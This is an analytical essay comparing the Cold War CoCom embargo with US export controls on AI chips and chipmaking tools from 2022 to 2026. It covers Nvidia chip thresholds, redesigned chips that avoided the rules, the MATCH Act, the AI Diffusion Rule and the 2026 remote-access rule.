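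A government could request an exception to make a forbidden sale. Delegates considered these requests every week, and a single objection was enough to block one. Lind and Mastanduno write that exceptions ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reports that CoCom approved only 4,423 from 1971 to 1975, or just under 900 a year, and 1,035 in 1978. Their value rose much faster than their number, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, or roughly elevenfold after inflation. The United States, which was reputed to want the strictest embargo, accounted for nearly half of the exceptions between 1971 and 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests this was because many of the controlled goods were computers, for which American firms were often the preferred or only supplier.

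CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. They share a control list and exchange information about sales, but the arrangement names no target country, and each government decides for itself what to license.

### The list

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the chip controls as a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning tight limits on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. American officials had wanted the same for CoCom, but Lind and Mastanduno name several pressures that worked against it. The Soviet civilian economy supplied the army, so almost any advanced good could look military. Presidents also restricted exports to punish Soviet behaviour unrelated to technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky.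 And members of Congress watched for embarrassing cases, which made officials cautious about approving any export. They found one in 1979, when the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which ran on Western equipment that nobody had thought strategic.

The largest change in what the United States tried to control came from a Pentagon advisory panel led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The Bucy Report of 1976 argued that "technology is not science and it is not products", but the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product. A country that learns to make computers, instead of buying one, can produce thousands and adapt them for missiles. The Defense Department then listed critical technologies in fifteen areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. But because know-how is equally useful in civilian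 and military factories, the new approach blurred the line between them. The panel even saw reason to control ordinary commercial computers, because their wide use would improve Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

Concern about know-how predated Bucy. The historian Mario Daniels (2013) traces CoCom to ideas about controlling the spread of knowledge, which grew out of the Allied seizure of German know-how after the war and American alarm at Soviet spying. The Commerce memorandum of 1948 supports him. In it, Commerce officials complained that they had no definite control over unclassified technical data or over technicians who went to work in Eastern Europe, and they suggested that the State Department look harder at passports and visas.

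Whether CoCom's own list kept growing is a separate question. The committee never published the list, but the researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre reconstructed its length from national lists and interviews.

| Date | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

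The list more than tripled around the start of the Korean War, lost well over half its items by the summer of 1958, and then changed little for almost twenty years. The count is rough, since one entry can cover a single type of lathe or every computer above a certain speed. Even so, the members cut the list when the Europeans wanted to trade, as well as expanding it when they were frightened. Lind and Mastanduno's evidence for expansion comes mostly from the late 1970s and 1980s, and much of it concerns American policy and what Washington asked of its partners.

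CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so less worried members could resist American proposals. The United States now writes its chip rules alone and negotiates with each ally separately, so no committee can limit the list of controlled items.

### Quarrels among the allies

The worst quarrel began in December 1981, when Poland's government declared martial law. President Reagan imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union, which was then building a gas pipeline to Western Europe with European equipment. In 1982 he extended the sanctions to foreign companies that used American technology. This was an extraterritorial control, one that applies American law to goods and firms outside the United States. Margaret Thatcher, whose government was already struggling with unemployment, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the order and honour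 their contracts, and Reagan dropped the sanctions that November. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the embargo left the Soviet Union almost unaffected.

The United States imposed these sanctions without CoCom's agreement. The episode is therefore better evidence about unilateral American orders than about the committee, which lasted another twelve years. It is still a bad sign for the chip controls, because Washington relies on the same kind of order to reach chips and chipmaking machines made abroad.

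Lind and Mastanduno argue that cooperation was easier during the Cold War than it is now. The CoCom countries belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and their trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of their total. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and neither Germany nor the Netherlands faces a direct military threat from it. CoCom's decisions also took effect for all members at once. Washington announced its chip controls before its partners did, and Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile chips and lithography machines.

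Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two export control specialists, have called for a successor to CoCom made up of technologically advanced democracies. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They expect that a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between Washington and Beijing, that some would refuse, and that Washington would then punish them. They may be right about South Korea, but CoCom's record also supports the proposal, since a committee could have closed the gap that allowed the stockpiling, and its weaker members could have resisted an ever longer control list.

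### Leaks

Soviet leaders knew early on that the West was better at developing new technology, and they organised to take it. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and know-how. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents doing this worldwide, including some sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. They placed people in Western firms, bribed customs officials and set up dummy companies. CIA deputy director John McMahon said in 1982 that intelligence operations had produced about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. This figure shows that the embargo leaked badly, but it also suggests that licensing had narrowed the legal route, because a country that can buy a machine openly has less need to steal it.

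Governments permitted other technology exports. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

In the best-known case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to cut quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but learning that French firms were already selling similar machines gave it both a motive and an excuse to agree. The French government excused its firms' sales on the grounds that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well.

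American intelligence analysts found the propellers in 1987. The machines were probably only part of the reason NATO could no longer track the submarines, though Lind and Mastanduno treat them as the whole reason. The Soviet navy had begun to make its submarines quieter before the machines arrived, partly because John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, had revealed how easily the US Navy could follow them.

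The leaks did their most measurable damage in electronics. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Later, the Defense Department used documents from a KGB defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

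These estimates conflict. A lead of at least ten years in the mid-1970s can hardly have shrunk to two to five years by 1978, unless Mountain was measuring something else. The gap is large in practical terms because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so a lead of *L* years meant chips with roughly 2^(*L*/2) times as many transistors. Mountain's range implies 2 to 6 times as many, and the Defense Department's figure for the mid-1970s implies 32 to 64 times as many. The people who made the estimates also had a stake in the answer. Mountain was judging his own programme, and in the early 1980s the Reagan administration was pressing for tighter controls.

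### Why the Soviet Union lagged

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted but could not make good use of it, and that this failure mattered more than the leaks. Planners set each factory a production quota, which a manager might miss if he stopped to install a new process. He also had no competitors forcing him to modernize. Little of what the military learned reached civilian industry. Soviet engineers often worked by copying, and by the time they had reproduced a Western chip plant, the West had moved on to newer technology.

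The Soviet chemical industry is the most telling case, because Western firms openly sold it a good deal of equipment. The economist Philip Hanson found that these purchases left Soviet factories dependent on foreign suppliers instead of helping them learn to manage alone. The managers of one plant made a British exporter rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. If Soviet industry lagged even where it could buy from the West, the embargo cannot have been the main cause of the lag.

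Hanson nevertheless concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, because it helped to delay progress. His two findings fit together. Suppose the Soviet Union gets hold of a Western chip *a* years after it first appears, and needs another *b* years to make its own version. Then

lag = *a* + *b*.

Poor management lengthens *b*, while an embargo lengthens *a* and can also lengthen *b* by keeping out the production machinery, spare parts and foreign engineers that would speed up the copying. If *a* is two years and *b* is six, poor absorption accounts for three-quarters of the lag, and the embargo may still have added up to two years.

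The leaks are evidence that controls could cause delay. The Defense Department calculated that stolen chips and machines had halved the American lead in microelectronics, which could not have happened if Soviet factories had been unable to use foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that the Soviet military was reasonably good at innovation, since it got first pick of money, equipment and the best engineers. Their explanation therefore fits the civilian economy better than the weapons industry, which was CoCom's main target. The controls probably did delay the weapons industry, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

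The same sum gives a different result for a rival that learns quickly, as Lind and Mastanduno believe China does. If *a* stays at two years but *b* drops to one, the lag falls from eight years to three. Smuggling that defeated the embargo and brought *a* down to zero would have erased a quarter of the United States' lead over the slow learner, but would erase two-thirds of its lead over the quick one.

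## Blocking routes as they open: US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States has revised its AI chip rules repeatedly since October 2022, often after Chinese buyers found a gap in them. Kennan's counter-force was also reactive. New chips and new rules usually have public dates, so anyone can estimate how long a route to China stayed open, whereas officials in CoCom's day seldom knew when a leak had started.

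### How BIS rates a chip

The main test is total processing performance (TPP). In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, scores exactly 4,800, the main threshold. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

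The A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020, performs 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold.

The second test is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the A100 in half. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, under 4,800, but half the area, so the density would stay at 6.0. BIS applies its main control to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so the control would cover both halves. A quarter of an A100 would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall below the 1,600 minimum, but the buyer would have to wire together four times as many chips.

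A lower tier covers weaker data-centre chips. It includes chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could send these chips to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Under the October 2023 thresholds |
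|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Main control |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Main control |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Main control |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |

The H20 is as large as the H100 but has about 15 per cent of its arithmetic speed. It falls 32 points below the lower tier's TPP threshold and 0.3 below its density threshold, because Nvidia designed it to comply with the rule. The H200 is a better chip than the H100 but has the same TPP, because its advantage is in memory, which TPP doesn't include.

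### Moves and answers

In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that selling the A100 or H100 to China would require a licence, and on 7 October it published a general rule. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to score at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The second condition made some sense, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. It also left out gaming cards, which calculate quickly but exchange data slowly with other chips.

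In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Both chips kept their full arithmetic speed for AI work, and engineers could offset much of the slowdown in the links by arranging the work so that chips exchanged less data.

BIS responded in October 2023. It had learned that chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", so it dropped the condition about links and added the density test. It also extended the licence requirement to many countries beyond China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, because Chinese firms had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October BIS told Nvidia to comply at once.

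Nvidia's distributors were taking orders for the H20 by February 2024. Its low TPP made it a poor chip for training, but it was well suited to running finished models. To produce each new token for a user, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so for a single user

time per token ≥ size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth.

The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second from memory, and the H100 reads 3.35. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, the H20 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds per token and the H100 at least 20.9. The H20 can therefore generate tokens faster despite being the weaker chip, though the H100 is faster when a chip serves many users at once and arithmetic becomes the limit.

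The next large update, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), introduced a control on high-bandwidth memory, which is memory chips stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. The control covered stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. But it did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so each H20 shipped to China still contained 96 gigabytes of it.

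The same update widened American authority over chipmaking machines built abroad. The foreign direct product rules, which BIS already used to control chips made in Taiwan, now also covered machines that contained a chip made with American technology. That could include almost any modern machine. BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls.

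In April 2025 the Trump administration closed the H20 route by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speeds. By July the administration had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

BIS next addressed a gap in its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. From late September 2025, the affiliates rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones. After about six weeks, and following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, a Federal Register notice suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. BIS expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245 over the year,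 though that may understate the trade affected, since exporters seldom apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule's return until January 2027 without giving a reason. The same day, China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months and linked the decision to trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Kennan wanted resistance that the rival could not wear down or wait out, but here each government has made its restrictions negotiable.

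### The H200 exception

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its rules on exporting advanced chips to China. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just under the first limit. The H200 qualifies easily, even though it has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, whose sales the same administration had stopped only nine months earlier.

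The written conditions are strict. An exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through America first. The US government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive there. Because the exception covers only users in China and Macau, BIS would still presume refusal if a Chinese company wanted the same chip for a data centre in Singapore.

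Licensing depends on the officials who handle it as well as on the written conditions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Few chips were exported at first. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Beijing had become the main obstacle. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but the Chinese government required most of them to stay outside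 the mainland.

Nvidia told investors in November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) added that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 600,000 chips at $25,000 each would be worth $15 billion, about six times the reported sales. Nvidia may not have booked most of them as sold yet, or the count may be too high.

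### How long the routes stayed open

The table below gives the lag for the main openings. For a redesigned chip, the lag runs from when Nvidia announced it or distributors began taking orders. For most of the others, it runs from the October 2022 rule, which left them open. For rented chips, it runs from October 2023, when BIS described the problem in print, so the true lag is longer.

| Route | Open from | Closed | Lag (months) |
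|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower links (A800, later H800) | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 |
| Purchases abroad by Chinese companies' subsidiaries | October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 |
| The H20 | February 2024 | April 2025; reopened July 2025 | 14 |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 |
| Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies | October 2022 or earlier | September 2025; reopened November 2025 | 35 |
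| Chips rented in foreign data centres | October 2023 or earlier | November 2026 | 37 |

BIS took about a year to address redesigned chips, and two or three times as long to address memory, ownership and renting. A redesigned chip is easy to restrict because its specifications are public and BIS can set a new numerical limit in a rule. Controls on renting or ownership require companies to find out who their customers are and who owns them, which gives many more businesses reason to object.

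Politics also affected the pace of new controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes steady annual updates that ended in December 2024. The H20 letter and the affiliates rule followed, but the administration reversed both within months. The next lasting expansion was the November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, it came as lawyers were predicting intense scrutiny from Congress.

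Whether a year's delay ruins a control depends partly on how long the goods last. Suppose a route delivers the same number of chips every month, and each chip stays useful for *T* months. If nobody closes the route, the buyer's stock grows until old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive, at which point it equals *T* months of deliveries. If BIS closes the route after *L* months, the stock stops at *L* months of deliveries, so

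share of the full stock that gets through = *L* / *T*.

If chips last five years, the A800 route delivered 11/60, or 18 per cent, of the stock that would have built up had it stayed open. The H20 route delivered 23 per cent before it was first closed, and the memory route delivered 43 per cent. By this estimate, even a slow regulator blocks most of the potential supply.

That overstates the regulator's success, because buyers place orders early when they expect a route to close. If they bought at three times the normal rate, the A800 route would have delivered 55 per cent of its potential stock instead of 18. Nvidia's accounts suggest that demand for the H20 was strong up to the ban. The company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and had orders for another $2.5 billion that it could not ship.

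Chips that had already reached China kept working. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after BIS had stopped sales of that chip. Firm resistance in Iran in 1946 helped to get Soviet troops to leave, but a new chip rule does not remove the chips already in Chinese data centres.

A bigger problem is that one route tended to open as another closed. Chinese companies could lawfully order at least one of these redesigned chips in about 25 of the 29 months between November 2022 and April 2025. If the reactive rules were meant to stop Nvidia from selling AI chips to China, they failed.

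The rules did make the available chips worse. A Chinese buyer who could order H800s in mid-2023 had to settle for H20s in 2024, and almost seven H20s were needed to match the arithmetic speed of one H800. This was a real handicap for training large models, but a much smaller one for running finished models. The H200 exception would largely remove this handicap if Beijing let the chips in.

Delay matters less with rented computing in one respect, because a customer who loses access keeps no chips. BIS took at least 37 months to act on renting, but an effective rule could cut off access in a day. The customer would still have any models trained before then.

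### Fewer places to guard

Applied to chips, strongpoint defence would mean guarding the factories that make the best lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. It also dominates the next most advanced kind, immersion machines, which pass deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Nikon of Japan is the only other established supplier of immersion machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

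ASML sold 173 machines of these two kinds in 2024, while Nvidia ships millions of AI processors a year. Each ASML machine takes up a good part of a room, and ASML's engineers install it, so an inspector could keep track of every one.

Physics explains why the machines matter so much. The finest line that a machine can print in a single exposure is roughly

0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

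where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can use. Immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives lines about 36 nanometres wide. Standard extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 10.

The Dutch government has withheld permission to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there. This is the clearest success of a barrier set up in advance. Buyers had no chance to import machines before the restriction took effect, so later controls did not have to deal with machines already in China.

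Factories can get around the controls with less advanced immersion machines, which can print finer patterns if each pattern is split across several exposures. This takes longer and ruins more chips, but Huawei was selling a phone with a processor made this way in 2023.

The allies' delay left another gap. The US restricted its toolmakers in October 2022, but Japan and the Netherlands did not introduce their own controls until the summer and autumn of 2023, and ASML could deliver some machines under existing licences until the end of that year. ASML's sales to China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to more than €7 billion in 2023 and about €10 billion in 2024. Much of that equipment was for making ordinary chips, so the totals do not show how much reached advanced factories, but the increase fits the stockpiling that Lind and Mastanduno describe.

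Other gaps arise from how the rules define a forbidden customer. Many of the controls apply only when a tool is going to an advanced factory, which Tom's Hardware describes as one making logic chips below the 16/14-nanometre generation, working memory below 18 nanometres, or flash storage with 128 or more layers. A company can therefore buy a machine for a less advanced production line and later use it to make more advanced chips. Manufacturing Dive's summary of a bill in Congress also lists front companies, subsidiaries and allied countries as ways around the controls. China has also been paying its own toolmakers to replace foreign machines, and those toolmakers can buy foreign components. BIS tried to limit this in December 2024 by controlling more parts and listing more Chinese toolmakers.

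The current controls are weak on servicing. Lithography machines need spare parts, software and regular maintenance by their maker's engineers, and the ones China bought during the lag will keep running as long as ASML provides these. A ban on servicing would gradually reduce the value of the machines already installed. Washington has no similar leverage over H800 chips, which don't need Nvidia's engineers to keep them running.

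### The MATCH bill

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would use that hold. Members of the House introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. It has 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to put three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill. In early December, Congress had still not decided on the MATCH Act.

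The proposed MATCH Act would restrict China's access to immersion lithography machines and set tighter limits for the facilities of five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that under the bill ASML could no longer sell or service chip machines in China, which would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with those of the United States. After that, the United States could extend its own rules to their companies' machines.

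The House committee softened the bill's original text on cryogenic etching, a method of cutting deep, narrow holes in very cold silicon. Tom's Hardware considers that a small concession, since BIS already restricts these tools for advanced factories. The largest change, in its view, is that the bill would put controls into law, whereas BIS can currently write, suspend or waive most chip rules on its own.

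CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets. It also notes a commercial motive, since American toolmakers lose business when foreign rivals can sell tools that they cannot. The security argument may still hold, but this motive gives the Dutch reason to suspect they are being asked to protect American market share.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which benefits from any quarrel between Washington and Europe, but the Dutch had been lobbying openly against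 the bill since June. Germany has its own interest because ASML buys essential parts from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage. He may be right if he meant that companies obey European law. But European law permits sales that Washington would like to stop, so the two sides disagree about what counts as a leak.

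Because there are few suppliers, the United States has few points to guard, but most of them are in other countries. It has no maker of advanced lithography machines. It can threaten the Dutch company ASML, which depends on American parts, including light sources made in California. But when it tried the same kind of pressure over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, it backed down within months. The strongest barrier in the system, on extreme ultraviolet machines, exists because the Dutch government agreed to it.

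### Reacting to evidence or ruling in advance

The first argument for reactive rules is that broad ones can hurt American trade. In 2022 BIS said it wanted to focus on the most advanced technology without weakening American companies. When a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods if the rules were too broad, BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American firms at a disadvantage. A broad rule also immediately burdens buyers nobody suspects of wrongdoing, while its benefits depend on guesses about what a rival will do.

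Thresholds meant for data-centre chips can easily catch gaming cards too. When BIS dropped the test for link speed in 2023, the rule caught Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia had a slightly slower version ready for Chinese gamers by the end of the year. BIS had foreseen part of the problem and exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or sold for data centres. Without that exemption, the density test would have caught more ordinary graphics cards with each new generation.

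Reactive rules also let officials learn. BIS received 43 comments covering 78 topics on its first rule, and changed several provisions in response. For example, it replaced a vague catch-all clause with additions to nine entries on its control list. It also learned from the A800 and H800 that link speed was a poor test of which chips to restrict.

But that lesson came only after 11 months of nearly unrestricted sales, many of which BIS could have prevented. The rule covered only chips with fast links, so slowing the links was an obvious way around it. The bureau understood the danger of delay. When companies asked for more time to prepare for new rules, it replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The same reasoning applies to a loophole that stays open for a year.

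Narrow rules are also harder to follow. BIS admitted in its December 2024 rule that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls". Complexity burdens small exporters the most, and it helps any company with enough engineers and lawyers to work out exactly what the rule still allows.

The record favours advance rules for chipmaking machines and memory because both have few suppliers, a machine can work for decades, and the one barrier imposed before any deliveries has held. The choice is closer for finished chips. A simple TPP limit in 2022, with an exemption for gaming cards, would have stopped the A800 and H800 but missed the H20, whose strength was memory. A limit broad enough to catch everything useful for AI would have restricted a good deal of ordinary trade.

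Advance rules also need a government that will keep them in force. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, its most ambitious attempt to set worldwide terms in advance, before companies had to comply. A law such as the MATCH Act would be harder to trade away in a negotiation than a BIS rule, but also harder to correct if Congress chose the wrong measure, as BIS did with link speeds in 2022.

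## Third countries as the buffer: diverted chips and rented computing

BIS has tried two ways of turning third countries into a buffer between American chips and China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025 and never enforced, would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The rule that formally replaced it on 19 November 2026 names only five countries, but it requires suppliers to find out who rents the chips in data centres everywhere else.

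### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including all five countries in the 2026 rule | A cap of 790 million TPP for each country from 2025 to 2027, not counting small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer |
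| Third | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of refusal |

An H100 scores 15,824 TPP, so each country's cap came to about 50,000 chips and the small-order allowance to about 1,700. Buyers using the allowance had to certify that they met its terms. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s). Cloud companies from first-tier countries could get a general approval to build in second-tier countries if they kept no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one of them.

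Caps on nearly every country have an advantage over restrictions on a short list of suspect countries, because a smuggler who loses one route faces a limit in the next country too. But they burden countries that nobody suspects. Poland was in the second tier, as were Greece and Turkey, the first two countries to receive American aid under containment. The American chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the rule set quotas by country on mainstream computing products, regardless of what buyers wanted them for.

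On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster recalls that industry and American allies had protested against it. But BIS did not remove the text from its regulations for another eighteen months, and the delay caused problems with an older control.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its own worldwide licensing system. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing that system, exporters began asking whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, but BIS told genuine data-centre operators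 that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice.

### Renting without exporting

The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies bought through foreign subsidiaries, but not computing power that they rented. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS said that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations. BIS repeated this view in 2014. An export meant sending hardware or code abroad, and a customer who rents processing time receives neither. A Malaysian company could therefore buy chips lawfully and rent them to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them.

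Chinese developers openly rented computing in third countries. In March 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives that held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. If each server held eight chips of the H100's class, the company could use about 2,400 chips, with a combined TPP of about 38 million, without bringing any of them into China.

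### The November 2026 rule

The new rule regulates the supply of chips and still does not treat renting as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, "wherever located", that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in D:5 countries or Macau. The bureau's regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

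Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. This applies to one data centre, or to the combined total of several linked ones that share work as a single system. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have had about three times the threshold.

Past training runs show roughly what the threshold allows. DeepSeek trained V3 in about eight weeks on 2,048 H800s. With 758 chips of the same speed, it would have needed about five months. Training Llama 3.1 on those chips, at 40 per cent of peak speed, would have taken about four years. The limit therefore rules out renting enough computing power in one place to train a frontier model in a useful time, but a patient developer could still train something like V3.

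The requirement also applies when the use of the chips changes later. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and then rents a significant volume to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a licence face "future export restrictions", so under this clause they risk losing their supply of new chips.

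Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users, are exempt. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a lot to a company like ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, but chips used to recommend videos can also train language models.

BIS will judge the data-centre applications case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips abroad. The rule narrows the old difference between renting and buying but does not remove it.

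The rule applies according to where the customer has its headquarters, so it covers a data centre in Norway as much as one in Malaysia. Some press accounts misstate this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that the restrictions apply to data centres located in countries under US arms embargoes. Johnson also applied the 90-day deadline to companies with pending chip sales, but it applies to data centres that already serve affected customers.

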